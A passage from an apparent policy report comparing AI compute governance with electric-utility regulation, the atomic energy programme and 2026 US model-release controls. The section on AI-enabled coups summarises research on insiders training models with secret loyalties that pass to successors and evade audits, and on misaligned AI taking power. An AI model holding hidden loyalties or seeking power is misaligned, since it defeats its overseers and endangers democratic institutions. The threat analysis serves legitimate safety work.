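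The industry also tried to shape public opinion. DeSmog (2023) quotes the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway as saying that its trade association represented more than 500 companies with over 90 per cent of national electricity output. TIME's *Power Probe* describes the first phase of the FTC's inquiry as a study of the industry's propaganda in schools, colleges and the press. The hearings made front-page news when they revealed FTC findings on ties between utilities and newspapers. The industry estimated that it spent roughly $25 million to $30 million a year on advertising in the late 1920s, though much of this went to selling power and appliances. The political spending is hard to separate because companies booked it as a business expense and tried to recover it from customers.

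In 1926 Insull gave about $125,000 to the Senate campaign of Frank Smith, who was then chairman of the Illinois commission that regulated Insull's companies. Smith won the election, but the Senate refused to seat him.

### The 1935 Act and its slow enforcement

Roosevelt wanted to abolish most utility holding companies. The Senate largely agreed, but the House preferred to regulate them instead. Utilities campaigned hard against the bill, and a Senate inquiry later found that they had sent Congress telegrams in the names of people who had never agreed to sign them. The final Act (U.S. Congress, 1935) listed control "exerted through disproportionately small investment" among the abuses of holding companies.

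The Public Utility Holding Company Act applied to any company with at least 10 per cent of a utility's voting shares, though companies operating mainly within one state could get an exemption. Companies without an exemption had to register with the SEC and ask its permission to issue securities or buy businesses. They could not borrow from their own utilities, and their service companies had to work for those utilities at cost. The break-up rule, which opponents called the "death sentence", generally limited each group to a single connected system in one region, plus closely related businesses. It also required groups to remove unnecessary layers of companies.

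Most holding companies refused to register until the Supreme Court upheld that requirement in 1938. By 1940, after what TIME called five years of "litigation and shadowboxing", the SEC had only just asked nine large groups to submit break-up plans. The Court upheld the regional rule in 1946. It also upheld the SEC's power to dissolve unnecessary holding companies, in a judgment available on FindLaw. The SEC had largely finished the break-ups by 1952, although Encyclopedia.pub's *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (2022) dates the end of one case, Electric Bond and Share, to 1961.

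The break-up worked in the sense that the pyramids disappeared. Kandel and colleagues found that surviving utility groups had an average of four levels in 1940 and two in 1950. They partly credit new taxes on dividends between companies, and groups in other industries shrank as well, so the Act was not the only cause. The break-up also took about seventeen years, and a comparable delay for AI would outlast at least two full generations of servers.

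### Commissions and co-operatives

The Act was meant to make state regulation possible again. A rate commission typically lets a utility collect

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × value of the plant)

and turns this total into prices. In exchange for a protected territory, the utility must serve everyone in it on published terms. The formula shows why the pyramids mattered to customers. Inflated service fees raised operating costs, and inflated asset values raised the last term. The FTC found that the 151 companies it studied had written up their assets by $1.4 billion. A companion law, the Federal Power Act, gave a federal commission authority over the interstate wholesale sales that states could not reach.

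None of this helped people without a power line. In 1935 more than 90 per cent of American farms had no electricity from a utility, mostly because companies expected to lose money on long lines with few customers. Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration that May to make low-interest loans. Private utilities showed little interest, so it lent mainly to farmers' co-operatives like those Lilienthal praised. Members paid a small fee to join and had one vote each. Some utilities responded by running lines to the most profitable farms in an area to weaken a co-operative's finances. By the early 1950s about nine in ten farms had power.

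Around 900 electric co-operatives still serve some 42 million people. Formally, they are about as democratic as a utility can be, but the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a research group that favours local ownership, found in 2016 that turnout was below 10 per cent in most of their board elections. Members seem to have cared much more about getting electricity than about governing the co-operatives that supplied it.

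### Did regulation lower prices?

In 1962 the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared average electricity prices in states with and without regulatory commissions at intervals between 1912 and 1937, allowing for city population, fuel costs, hydroelectric power and income. They found that commissions had no significant effect on the level of rates, and that shareholders in regulated states did no worse than those elsewhere. They suggested that utilities had little monopoly power in the long run, because customers could use other fuels or move, and that commissions could not tell what a well-run company's costs should be.

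Gregg Jarrell found in 1978 that states that set up commissions early had started with lower prices and profits than other states, and that both rose after regulation began. This fits the theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains regulation for its own benefit. Insull had called for state commissions as early as 1898, partly to escape city politicians and the threat of municipal ownership. William Hausman and John Neufeld found in 2002 that state regulation also lowered utilities' borrowing costs, which could have benefited customers as well as owners.

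The 1962 result is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In states without a commission, cities often controlled rates through their franchises, so Stigler and Friedland were comparing state regulation with city regulation. The period they studied also falls almost entirely before the 1935 Act took effect. Commissions could not yet regulate holding companies or interstate wholesale power, so Stigler and Friedland showed that weak commissions achieved little. Robert Meyer and Hayne Leland, using data from 1969 and 1974, found prices below what an unregulated monopolist would have charged, with large differences between states.

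The SEC asked Congress to repeal the Act in the early 1980s, arguing that it had achieved its purpose and that newer laws protected investors. The number of exempt electric holding companies had risen from 45 to 97, according to *Electricity Supply* (1991), a statement from the GAO, Congress's audit office. In 1994 SEC staff told the energy trader Enron that they would not treat its power-marketing business as an electric utility, in a letter reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Public Utility Holding Company Act*. In a 1995 study the SEC again favoured repeal, provided that regulators kept access to the companies' books. Congress repealed the Act in 2005 but let federal and state regulators inspect holding companies' records. Large mergers between distant utilities followed.

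### What utility rules would do to Google and OpenAI

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They think concentration in chips and cloud computing lets a few companies favour their own models and applications. Their central proposal is structural separation, which forbids a company from operating in two linked lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906, for example, stopped railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, so they could no longer favour their own coal over a competitor's.

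If the law barred companies from both selling cloud computing and developing AI models, Google would have to stop selling compute, stop developing Gemini, or split in two. After a split, Google DeepMind would rent chips as Anthropic does. Narechania and Sitaraman would let Google keep designing chips for now, because designing chips and running a cloud together may have technical benefits. OpenAI would gain suppliers with no model of their own to favour, but it could not rent out spare capacity from any data centres it came to own.

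A separation rule aimed at cloud providers would not cover Meta's chips, because Meta has no cloud division. The rule could also backfire. SpaceX both develops models and rents chips to Anthropic. If it had to choose between the two, it might keep the chips for its own models and stop renting them out, which would leave Anthropic with less compute. To prevent this, the law would have to limit how much compute a developer can own for private use, a much bigger intervention than the railway rule.

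Equal-access rules would let Google keep both businesses but require it to treat outside customers as it treats its own model team. Google would have to publish its prices and could not give Gemini priority. OpenAI might lose from this because, as probably the largest user of AI compute, it can negotiate terms that a university or start-up cannot. A regulator would allow a bulk discount only if serving a big customer cost less. Narechania and Sitaraman regard these rules as second best because they require someone to monitor how a company treats its own divisions, which is harder than seeing whether it owns a forbidden business.

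Equal treatment also doesn't settle how to ration chips when they run short. Google could cut every customer's allocation by the same percentage, serve customers in order of application or hold an auction, and each method would favour different users. If a public commission approved the method, it would have some power over allocation, which neither separation nor posted prices gives the public.

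A duty to serve would stop a provider from refusing or dropping a customer without good reason. Anthropic, which rents compute from competitors, would gain more from this than OpenAI. In electricity, the duty also means building enough capacity for expected demand, and Google would presumably ask for a utility's protected market and recovery of costs in return. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion, so each percentage point of allowed return would be worth $380 million in the first year. Economists have known since 1962 that this arrangement can encourage a company to overbuild, because it earns more by owning more. The duty also conflicts with safety, since a cloud company may have good reason to refuse someone who wants to build a weapon. Narechania and Sitaraman expect exceptions to open access, and suggest licensing users of cloud services or models where misuse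 is a concern.

Limits on cross-ownership would apply to the investments that tie AI developers to their suppliers. In October 2025 Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI. Court filings earlier that year put Google's stake in Anthropic at 14 per cent, without voting rights. The 1935 Act's test of 10 per cent of voting shares would not automatically have covered Google's stake, so a modern rule would need to cover loans, guarantees and cloud contracts too. Developers also use these ties to pay for compute. In 2024 the US Justice Department proposed, in its search case against Google, that the company sell its AI investments. Anthropic objected that this would hurt it and help its larger rivals. The department dropped the demand in March 2025 and asked for advance notice of future deals instead.

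Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest interoperability rules to make it easier to move work between clouds, and a research cloud that universities, non-profits and government would own as a co-operative. Electric co-operatives are an encouraging precedent, but they depended on cheap federal loans and equipment that lasted for decades. A compute co-operative would need new money every few years to replace its equipment.

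| Question | Holding-company utility around 1930 | Regulated private utility | Electric co-operative | Compute under the proposed rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides whether to build? | Managers at the top of the group | The company, often with a commission's approval | A board that members elect | The cloud company, as now |
| Who owns it? | Investors, with control at the top | Investors | Its customers | Investors, possibly separate from model developers |
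| Who allocates its use? | The company, under state rules | The company, with a duty to serve at approved rates | The board, for its members | The cloud company, on equal and published terms |
| Who can inspect it? | State commissions, but rarely the parent's books | State and federal regulators | Members and lenders | A regulator with access to prices and contracts |
| Who can stop or change it? | Mainly bankers and courts | Commissions, legislatures and courts | Members, by vote | A regulator, but mainly over terms of sale |

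### Competition, speed and capture

A household in 1930 could buy electricity from only one company, whereas OpenAI rents compute from several. Ownership of AI compute is only moderately concentrated by the standards of merger law, new cloud companies keep appearing, and good models come from unexpected developers. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* grants that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or beat large American AI companies with far fewer resources. He and Narechania had already answered that open models still need chips that someone owns, and that a company can favour its own products without being a monopolist. Across the whole industry, compute is more concentrated than electricity was, because the five hyperscalers' share of compute is close to the share of electricity that 16 groups had.

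This answer supports rules against self-preference better than it supports price control. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) considers private control most dangerous when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. A large developer choosing among five clouds can replace its provider, but a small laboratory that has built all its software around one cloud may meet all four conditions.

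Many people in the industry think AI changes too fast for utility rules. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the industry's structure is much more stable than its products, and that if legislators wait for certainty, the companies will become strong enough to block them. Events since 2024 partly support them. They named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the dominant clouds, and although Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX have since become important suppliers, the hyperscalers' combined share had risen by the end of 2025. Price regulation would suffer most from rapid change. If a commission based rates on what a company paid for its chips, it could keep those rates high long after newer chips had made the same work cheap.

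The history of Insull's commission chairman is a reason to take regulatory capture seriously. Narechania and Sitaraman's best defence is that a regulator has less to decide when it enforces a ban on owning two businesses than when it argues about costs every year. The record of the 1935 Act partly supports them. The SEC dismantled the pyramids despite fierce opposition, and the industry would have had many more chances to prevail if the agency had had to set every group's prices. But exemptions accumulated, and the industry eventually got the Act repealed.

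Supporters of the proposal also reject the claim that regulation would slow innovation. They point to the internet, where rules that kept network owners from favouring their own services helped independent applications grow. But Google's chips and models improve partly because the same company designs both, and it is still unclear how much of that benefit would remain if the chip and model divisions dealt with each other by contract.

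### What competition authorities have done

So far authorities have mostly studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested more than $20 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the developers had agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. The report described the risks but required no changes. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI without controlling it, and that the partnership therefore did not qualify for a merger investigation.

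Britain and the European Union have gone further on cloud services in general. In July 2025 Britain's competition authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 per cent of the UK market, and recommended considering whether to apply special conduct rules to them. That November the European Commission began investigating whether to bring both companies' clouds under its Digital Markets Act, which already restricts large platforms from favouring their own services. From January 2027, another EU law, the Data Act, will ban charges for switching cloud providers. The ban will help a customer with ordinary business software more than a developer whose contract reserves hundreds of thousands of chips.

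### Special electricity rates for data centres

State commissions already regulate data centres as electricity customers. A utility that builds lines and substations for a proposed data centre recovers the money from its other customers if the data centre is never built or uses less power than planned. To prevent this, AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, stopped accepting new data-centre connections there in 2023 and asked the state commission for a special tariff, a published set of rates and terms.

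Ohio's utility commission approved AEP Ohio's data centre tariff in July 2025 over the objections of large technology companies. New data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, for up to twelve years including a four-year start-up period. A site that reserves 1,000 megawatts and uses 400 pays as if it had used 850. Developers must also show that they can afford the commitment, and must pay a fee if they leave early. AEP Ohio then reported that data centre requests for power had fallen from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13, which suggests that many were speculative. Virginia's commission has approved similar terms for large customers of Dominion Energy, with fourteen-year contracts.

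These tariffs are the closest existing thing to utility regulation of AI compute, and a public body can enforce them without waiting for Congress. They protect households from some of the risk of the build-out, but they do not stop new demand from raising the market price of power. They also favour developers with strong credit, because a start-up will find it much harder than Google to guarantee twelve years of payments. A commission could in principle ask for more in return for a connection, such as reserved compute for public research, but its legal authority generally covers the sale of electricity and not how the customer uses it.

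## The atomic bomb programme and the idea of a single national AI project

In 1935 Congress regulated electric power but left most of the industry privately owned. In 1946 it made the federal government the owner of the country's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and of nearly every plant that produced it. People who want the United States to build the most capable AI in a single national project often use the atomic bomb programme as their model.

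### How Congress paid for a bomb it had not heard of

President Franklin Roosevelt approved a serious effort to develop an atomic bomb in October 1941, after talking with Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's defence research. Roosevelt confined policy decisions to six people, including himself. In June 1942 he approved full-scale plants, and that September General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers took charge of what became known as the Manhattan Project. Groves relied on the president's war powers and general army spending laws, and Congress passed no law that mentioned a bomb.

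The project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices. That is slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for building a one-gigawatt data centre. The cost was easier to hide because it was well under 1 per cent of American war spending. The first money came from the president's discretionary funds, and the army took most of the rest from broad budget headings such as "expediting production".

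By early 1944 the bomb programme's spending was too large to hide from everyone in Congress. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told three leaders of the House that February and four senators in June, and they got the money approved without a debate. Other legislators who noticed the construction learned less. Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war production, asked in 1943 about a huge plant in Washington state and dropped the matter at Stimson's request. In 1945 Congressman Albert Engel threatened to question the spending in public, and the army took him and four colleagues to see its uranium plants in Tennessee. Only about a dozen of the 531 members of Congress received an official briefing before Hiroshima. Truman learned the details after he became president in April 1945.

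Secrecy also limited what the project's scientists could do, and it kept people who did not know about the bomb out of the debate over its use. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first rejected published surrender terms. They sent the petition through official channels, and it never reached him. An opinion article in Common Dreams opposing a similar project for AI argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent. This is mostly right, although a panel of senior physicists did consider a harmless demonstration of the bomb and advised against relying on one.

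### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the war, the War Department proposed a part-time commission that could include serving military officers. Many of the project's scientists lobbied against this, and Senator Brien McMahon wrote a rival bill that put civilians in charge. The bill, which Truman signed in August 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) of five full-time civilian members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The first chairman was David Lilienthal, who came from the Tennessee Valley Authority.

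The AEC owned the material and the plants, but companies and universities ran most of the plants under contract. The AEC later built more plants to enrich uranium, including one near Portsmouth, Ohio, where developers now plan a data centre. Public ownership was easy to arrange in 1946 because the government already owned almost everything the law covered. By contrast, a government that wanted to own the country's AI compute would have to buy or seize it.

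The Act treated information about atomic weapons, fissile material and nuclear power as secret from the moment anybody thought of it, unless the AEC decided to release it. With most other secrets, an official has to decide to classify a document. Under this rule, which lawyers call "born secret", a private physicist could in principle break the law by publishing her own calculations. Courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government obtained an order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

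Congress gave itself unusual powers in return. The Act set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with nine members from each house, and required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed". Most committees have to ask for information and guess what to ask about. The Joint Committee also handled atomic bills for both houses, so neither chamber had a rival committee. From 1954 the AEC needed the committee's authorisation for construction projects, and from 1963 for its whole budget. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, in *Government of the Atom* (1963), considered it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

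The committee used this power to find problems that the executive had missed. In 1960 some of its members inspected American nuclear weapons at bases in Europe and found that little would prevent allied troops from taking them. Their complaints helped persuade President Kennedy to order electronic locks for the weapons in 1962. But the committee usually wanted more bombs and more reactors. In 1949 three of the five AEC commissioners, including Lilienthal, advised against rushing to build a hydrogen bomb, while McMahon, by then the committee's chairman, pressed for it. Truman decided to go ahead in January 1950, and most members of Congress never had a chance to debate the choice.

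### Why Congress abolished the commission

A 1954 law let companies own reactors under licence, and a 1964 law let them own the fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission now had to both promote the industry and regulate its safety. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency's approach to environmental reviews "makes a mockery of the Act" that required them. At hearings the following year, some of the agency's own experts questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work. After the 1973 oil crisis, politicians also wanted one agency for all kinds of energy.

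Congress abolished the AEC in a 1974 law that took effect the next January. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety regulation, and the weapons work passed to an energy research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Congress abolished the Joint Committee the same year. Critics thought it had become an advocate for the industry, and other committees wanted a share of energy policy.

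| Question | Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | Atomic Energy Commission, 1947–1974 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides whether it is built? | The president and a few advisers | The president and the AEC, with the Joint Committee's approval for construction from 1954 |
| Who owns it? | The federal government, through the army | The AEC; private owners too from 1954 for reactors and 1964 for fuel |
| Who allocates its use? | The president | The president for weapons, the AEC for most other uses |
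| Who can inspect it? | About a dozen members of Congress, late and briefly | The Joint Committee's 18 members and their staff |
| Who can stop or change it? | The president; Congress only if it knew what to refuse | The president, Congress and, increasingly, the courts |

### Did the bomb make presidents more powerful?

In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills argued that presidents learned from the Manhattan Project how to run large programmes with secret money and secret staff, and that control of the bomb after the war gave them a reason to treat emergency as permanent. In his view, this led to the modern classification system, covert operations and wars that Congress had not declared. Congress last declared war in 1942.

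In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry, who teaches literature at Harvard, argues on constitutional grounds that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy and that governments should eliminate them. The US Constitution lets only Congress declare war, and a conventional war also needs the cooperation of many soldiers, who can refuse to fight. A president can launch nuclear weapons without the approval of Congress or the cooperation of an army.

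Wills is persuasive about secrecy but less so about war. Presidents sent troops abroad without a declaration of war long before 1945, including several thousand to China in 1900. Truman fought in Korea with conventional forces, so a large peacetime army and the rivalry with the Soviet Union may explain more of the president's power to wage war than the bomb does. Presidential control of the bomb also began partly as civilian control. After Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody use another bomb without his approval, and in 1948 he refused to hand the stockpile to the armed forces.

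Congress has also kept power over which weapons are built. It refused money for a nuclear "bunker buster" in 2005 and for a new warhead a few years later. The Senate approved a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and rejected a complete one in 1999. Legislators can therefore veto a weapon, but they have no formal part in deciding whether to use one that already exists. The president alone makes that decision, which gives him or her something close to allocation power.

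Winner's point that the bomb needs a rigid chain of command still seems sound, but the bomb does not require that only one person be at the top. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first.

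### From Manhattan Project to "Manhattan Project 2"

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at all mental work. This was its first recommendation of the year. The commission suggested giving AI, cloud and data centre companies long-term contracts and priority in obtaining supplies. It did not say whether there should be one project or several, or who would own the resulting systems. Gibbons reports that a few months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

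Official programmes have so far adopted the Manhattan Project's name more than its government ownership. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which is to connect the Department of Energy's laboratories and supercomputers with companies' AI models. A commentary from CAFE points out that the government owned the bomb it built in the 1940s and that Congress had declared war, whereas the Genesis Mission relies on private partners whose commercial terms were still undecided. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump suggested partial government ownership of AI companies, an idea the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders also supports.

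Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, objects that the main actors, intellectual property and investment in AI are all private, so no government can monopolise its development as the United States once did with fission. That makes a single project harder to create, but governments can still combine companies through means such as contracts, mergers and emergency powers.

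A merger of the five leading developers would make the use of compute considerably more concentrated. By Epoch's median estimates, the five together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, or 38 per cent of the roughly 16 million then in operation. Merging them would raise their contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for compute use from about 325 points to about 1,470. An index of ownership might not change at all, because cloud companies could still own the chips as they do now.

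### One project or several?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, tentatively concluded that centralising Western AGI development in one project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

When several projects compete for customers, outsiders get capable AI sooner and more cheaply. Each project can also notice and resist another's attempt to seize power. A single project would have no rival at home, and if the government ran it, companies would no longer act as a check on the state.

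Supporters of a single project can answer that a public body might have better formal checks than a private company. The AEC is a fair example, since the Senate confirmed its commissioners and a well-informed congressional committee oversaw it. But Congress created those checks after the war, when the bomb already existed, and a project started in a hurry might resemble the Manhattan Project more than the AEC.

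Security and speed don't clearly favour either a single national project or several separate ones. A government could guard one project more closely than five, but spies would try harder to infiltrate it, and a single theft could take everything. Merging American rivals might let them slow down for safety, but it might also convince China that it has to race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that other countries would be likely to threaten or sabotage an American Manhattan Project for AI.

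The case for several projects depends on how well they restrain one another, because each additional project adds people who might try to seize power. Suppose the leaders of each project have a 2 per cent chance of trying. The chance of at least one attempt is 2 per cent with one project and 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent, with five. Five projects are therefore safer only if the others cut an attempt's chance of success to less than about a fifth of what it would be with a single project. This is plausible if the five are about equally capable, but doubtful if one is far ahead.

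### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group might use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. It focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. Its summary identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters.

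Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared a new government, but it collapsed within days because officials would not carry out its orders and workers went on strike. If AI systems did enough of this work, people could no longer stop a coup by refusing to cooperate. Scarry worries about nuclear weapons for much the same reason, but AI could also replace the clerks and police officers needed to govern the country after a coup.

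That requires AI that is loyal to a few people. A head of state might openly insist on military systems that obey him even when an order is illegal. Alternatively, an insider at a developer might train a model to be secretly loyal to him. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and governments might install the later versions in their armed forces without knowing about the loyalty.

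Exclusive access is a separate danger and depends most directly on compute. One project might get far ahead of its rivals, particularly if its AI speeds up its research. Within a project, a few senior people might use models that nobody else can see. The more chips they control, the more copies they can run at once to plan, persuade or break into computers.

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several outside parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers seems the most practical measure, because governments already do it with other military equipment. It would stop one secret loyalty from spreading through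 an entire army, as long as the suppliers did not build on the same model.

Some of the other safeguards are harder to carry out. A capable model may be able to hide a loyalty from auditors. A rule that AI must never help with a coup works well when soldiers surround a parliament, but badly when two people claim to have won an election, because the model would have to decide who is the lawful president. Sharing a dangerous system with more people also makes theft and misuse more likely. The scenario requires AI that can do most of the work of a state, and armed forces that have handed much of their work to it. Those conditions are still some way off, but people can agree on rules about obedience more easily before they know whom the rules will obstruct.

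A plotter would also have to trust the AI. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued on LessWrong that anyone who attempts such a coup makes it very easy for misaligned systems to take power themselves, because the plotter could not easily use other people to control them. If so, a successful human coup might well lead to a takeover by AI.

### The American release controls of 2026

The US government has not created a single national AI project, but in 2026 it began to influence when leading companies could release their models, and to whom. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told officials to design a "voluntary framework" under which developers can give the government access to their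 most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using secret tests of their hacking ability. The order cites no particular statute for this, and it says that its section on new models does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a specific advanced model on national security grounds. The government was concerned about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*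 reports that the warning about this bypass apparently came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers of compute. The article criticises the decision as arbitrary because no formal test or agreed threshold supported it.

The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg obtained and published. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but its order covered foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States, but a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce could argue that customers can train a rival model on large numbers of answers.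 But the same rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it.

A small company sued on 23 June. A week later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic kept its chips throughout, but for 18 days it could not sell access to its two best models. The government had overruled the company on who could use its product, even though it owned none of the company's compute.

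On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said that the government had asked it to limit the release. In early July the administration reportedly cleared a wider launch. According to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the White House also began to choose which organisations would get early access to new models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. An official denied that the White House approves releases.

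### Is it a licensing system?

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, and argues this more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He writes that the treatment of Anthropic works as a threat to any developer that declines a "voluntary" request, even though no single step amounts to a licence. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that nobody outside the executive can check. The administration could, for instance, secretly make one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other. That would be a mild form of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues describe.

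The label fits only companies that keep their models closed, since the framework leaves out developers of open-weight models, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The system is also less legally secure than real licensing would be. Just Security, an online legal journal, argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit that no statute authorises. But a company would first have to sue, and one that needs the government's goodwill for contracts, export licences and future releases may prefer to comply.

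The administration finished the framework around 1 August and has not published it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the executive order makes the threshold for covered models secret, but not the framework. There is a reasonable case for hiding the tests, since a developer could otherwise tune a model to score just below the limit, but a weaker one for hiding the procedure from the public. Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked for the framework's release.

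The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September, and describes the case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the official list. The framework takes up seven pages. Another 46 pages are messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners may have early access to a model, and the government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. The government cites a seven-page draft of an executive order from May for its legal authority, but withholds the draft as private advice to the president.

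Trump has since added another body that answers to him, the Super Intelligence Force. It is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others, and has no budget or authority from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of its leaders, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

The 2026 AI controls have much of the secrecy of the atomic system without the institutions Congress attached to it. The Atomic Energy Act was a public law, Senate-confirmed commissioners carried it out, and 18 legislators had a right to know what the commissioners were doing. Congress has no comparable right to be informed about model releases. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, notes that the executive order does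 not define the models it covers and relies on money that Congress had already approved for other laws and programmes.

In July 2026, members of the House introduced two bills on emergency powers over advanced AI. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight in the Commerce Department. Conner would let a president restrict a model temporarily, as long as the government disclosed the decision, courts could review it and Congress could override it. A committee modelled on the Joint Committee would be a smaller step, and it could examine secret tests without publishing them. Its members would need short terms or some other safeguard, because the original committee's enthusiasm for its subject made it a poor judge of the nuclear industry.

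## The PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio: who controls an 8-gigawatt data centre

The Atomic Energy Commission built a uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, in southern Ohio, which the federal government wholly owned. The plant closed in 2001, and contractors are still cleaning up the contamination. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, now plans to build a private AI data centre, the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus, on and around the site. According to the company's SEC filing, which *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) examines, the campus would have 17 buildings with 472 megawatts of IT capacity each, or 8,024 megawatts in total. That is about 28 times as much as Huawei's campus at Horinger.

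OpenAI will be the tenant. It is expanding its computing capacity through Stargate, a $500 billion programme it announced with SoftBank and Oracle in January 2025. Stargate's national target was about 10 gigawatts, and this campus, in a county of about 27,000 people, would supply most of it. Officials broke ground in March 2026. SB Energy plans to open the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and finish the campus in 2032.

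### Who controls what

SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre, but it has little experience of doing so. It started in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and moved into AI infrastructure only in 2025, according to Latitude Media. SiliconANGLE reports that SB Energy's data centre business had a $430 billion backlog of projects but almost no revenue in the first half of 2026. A company in that position can borrow only if lenders trust its tenant or a guarantor to pay.

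OpenAI has agreed to lease the capacity for 20 years, with a separate lease for each building. It will start paying for a building only when the capacity is ready. OpenAI (2026) says it will use the site to train its most advanced models and to serve customers, so it will decide how to divide the machines between the two.

Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment at PORTS-Pike, under terms it announced with SB Energy in August (SB Energy, 2026). Each generation of equipment at the site could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, according to an Nvidia estimate reported on Webull. Servers wear out in a few years, and a tenant could normally switch to a cheaper supplier each time it replaced them, but OpenAI can't do this at PORTS-Pike while the exclusive arrangement lasts.

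By April the Department of Energy had leased about 189 acres, part of the campus, to a project company, according to its *Environmental Site Assessment (ESA) of Batch 1 Leased Property* (2026). But SB Energy told investors that a substantial majority of the buildings will stand on private land, where the department has no powers as a landlord. AEP Ohio, the regional utility, plans to build about 50 miles of very high-voltage line to the campus. SB Energy has promised to pay for the $4.2 billion transmission programme.

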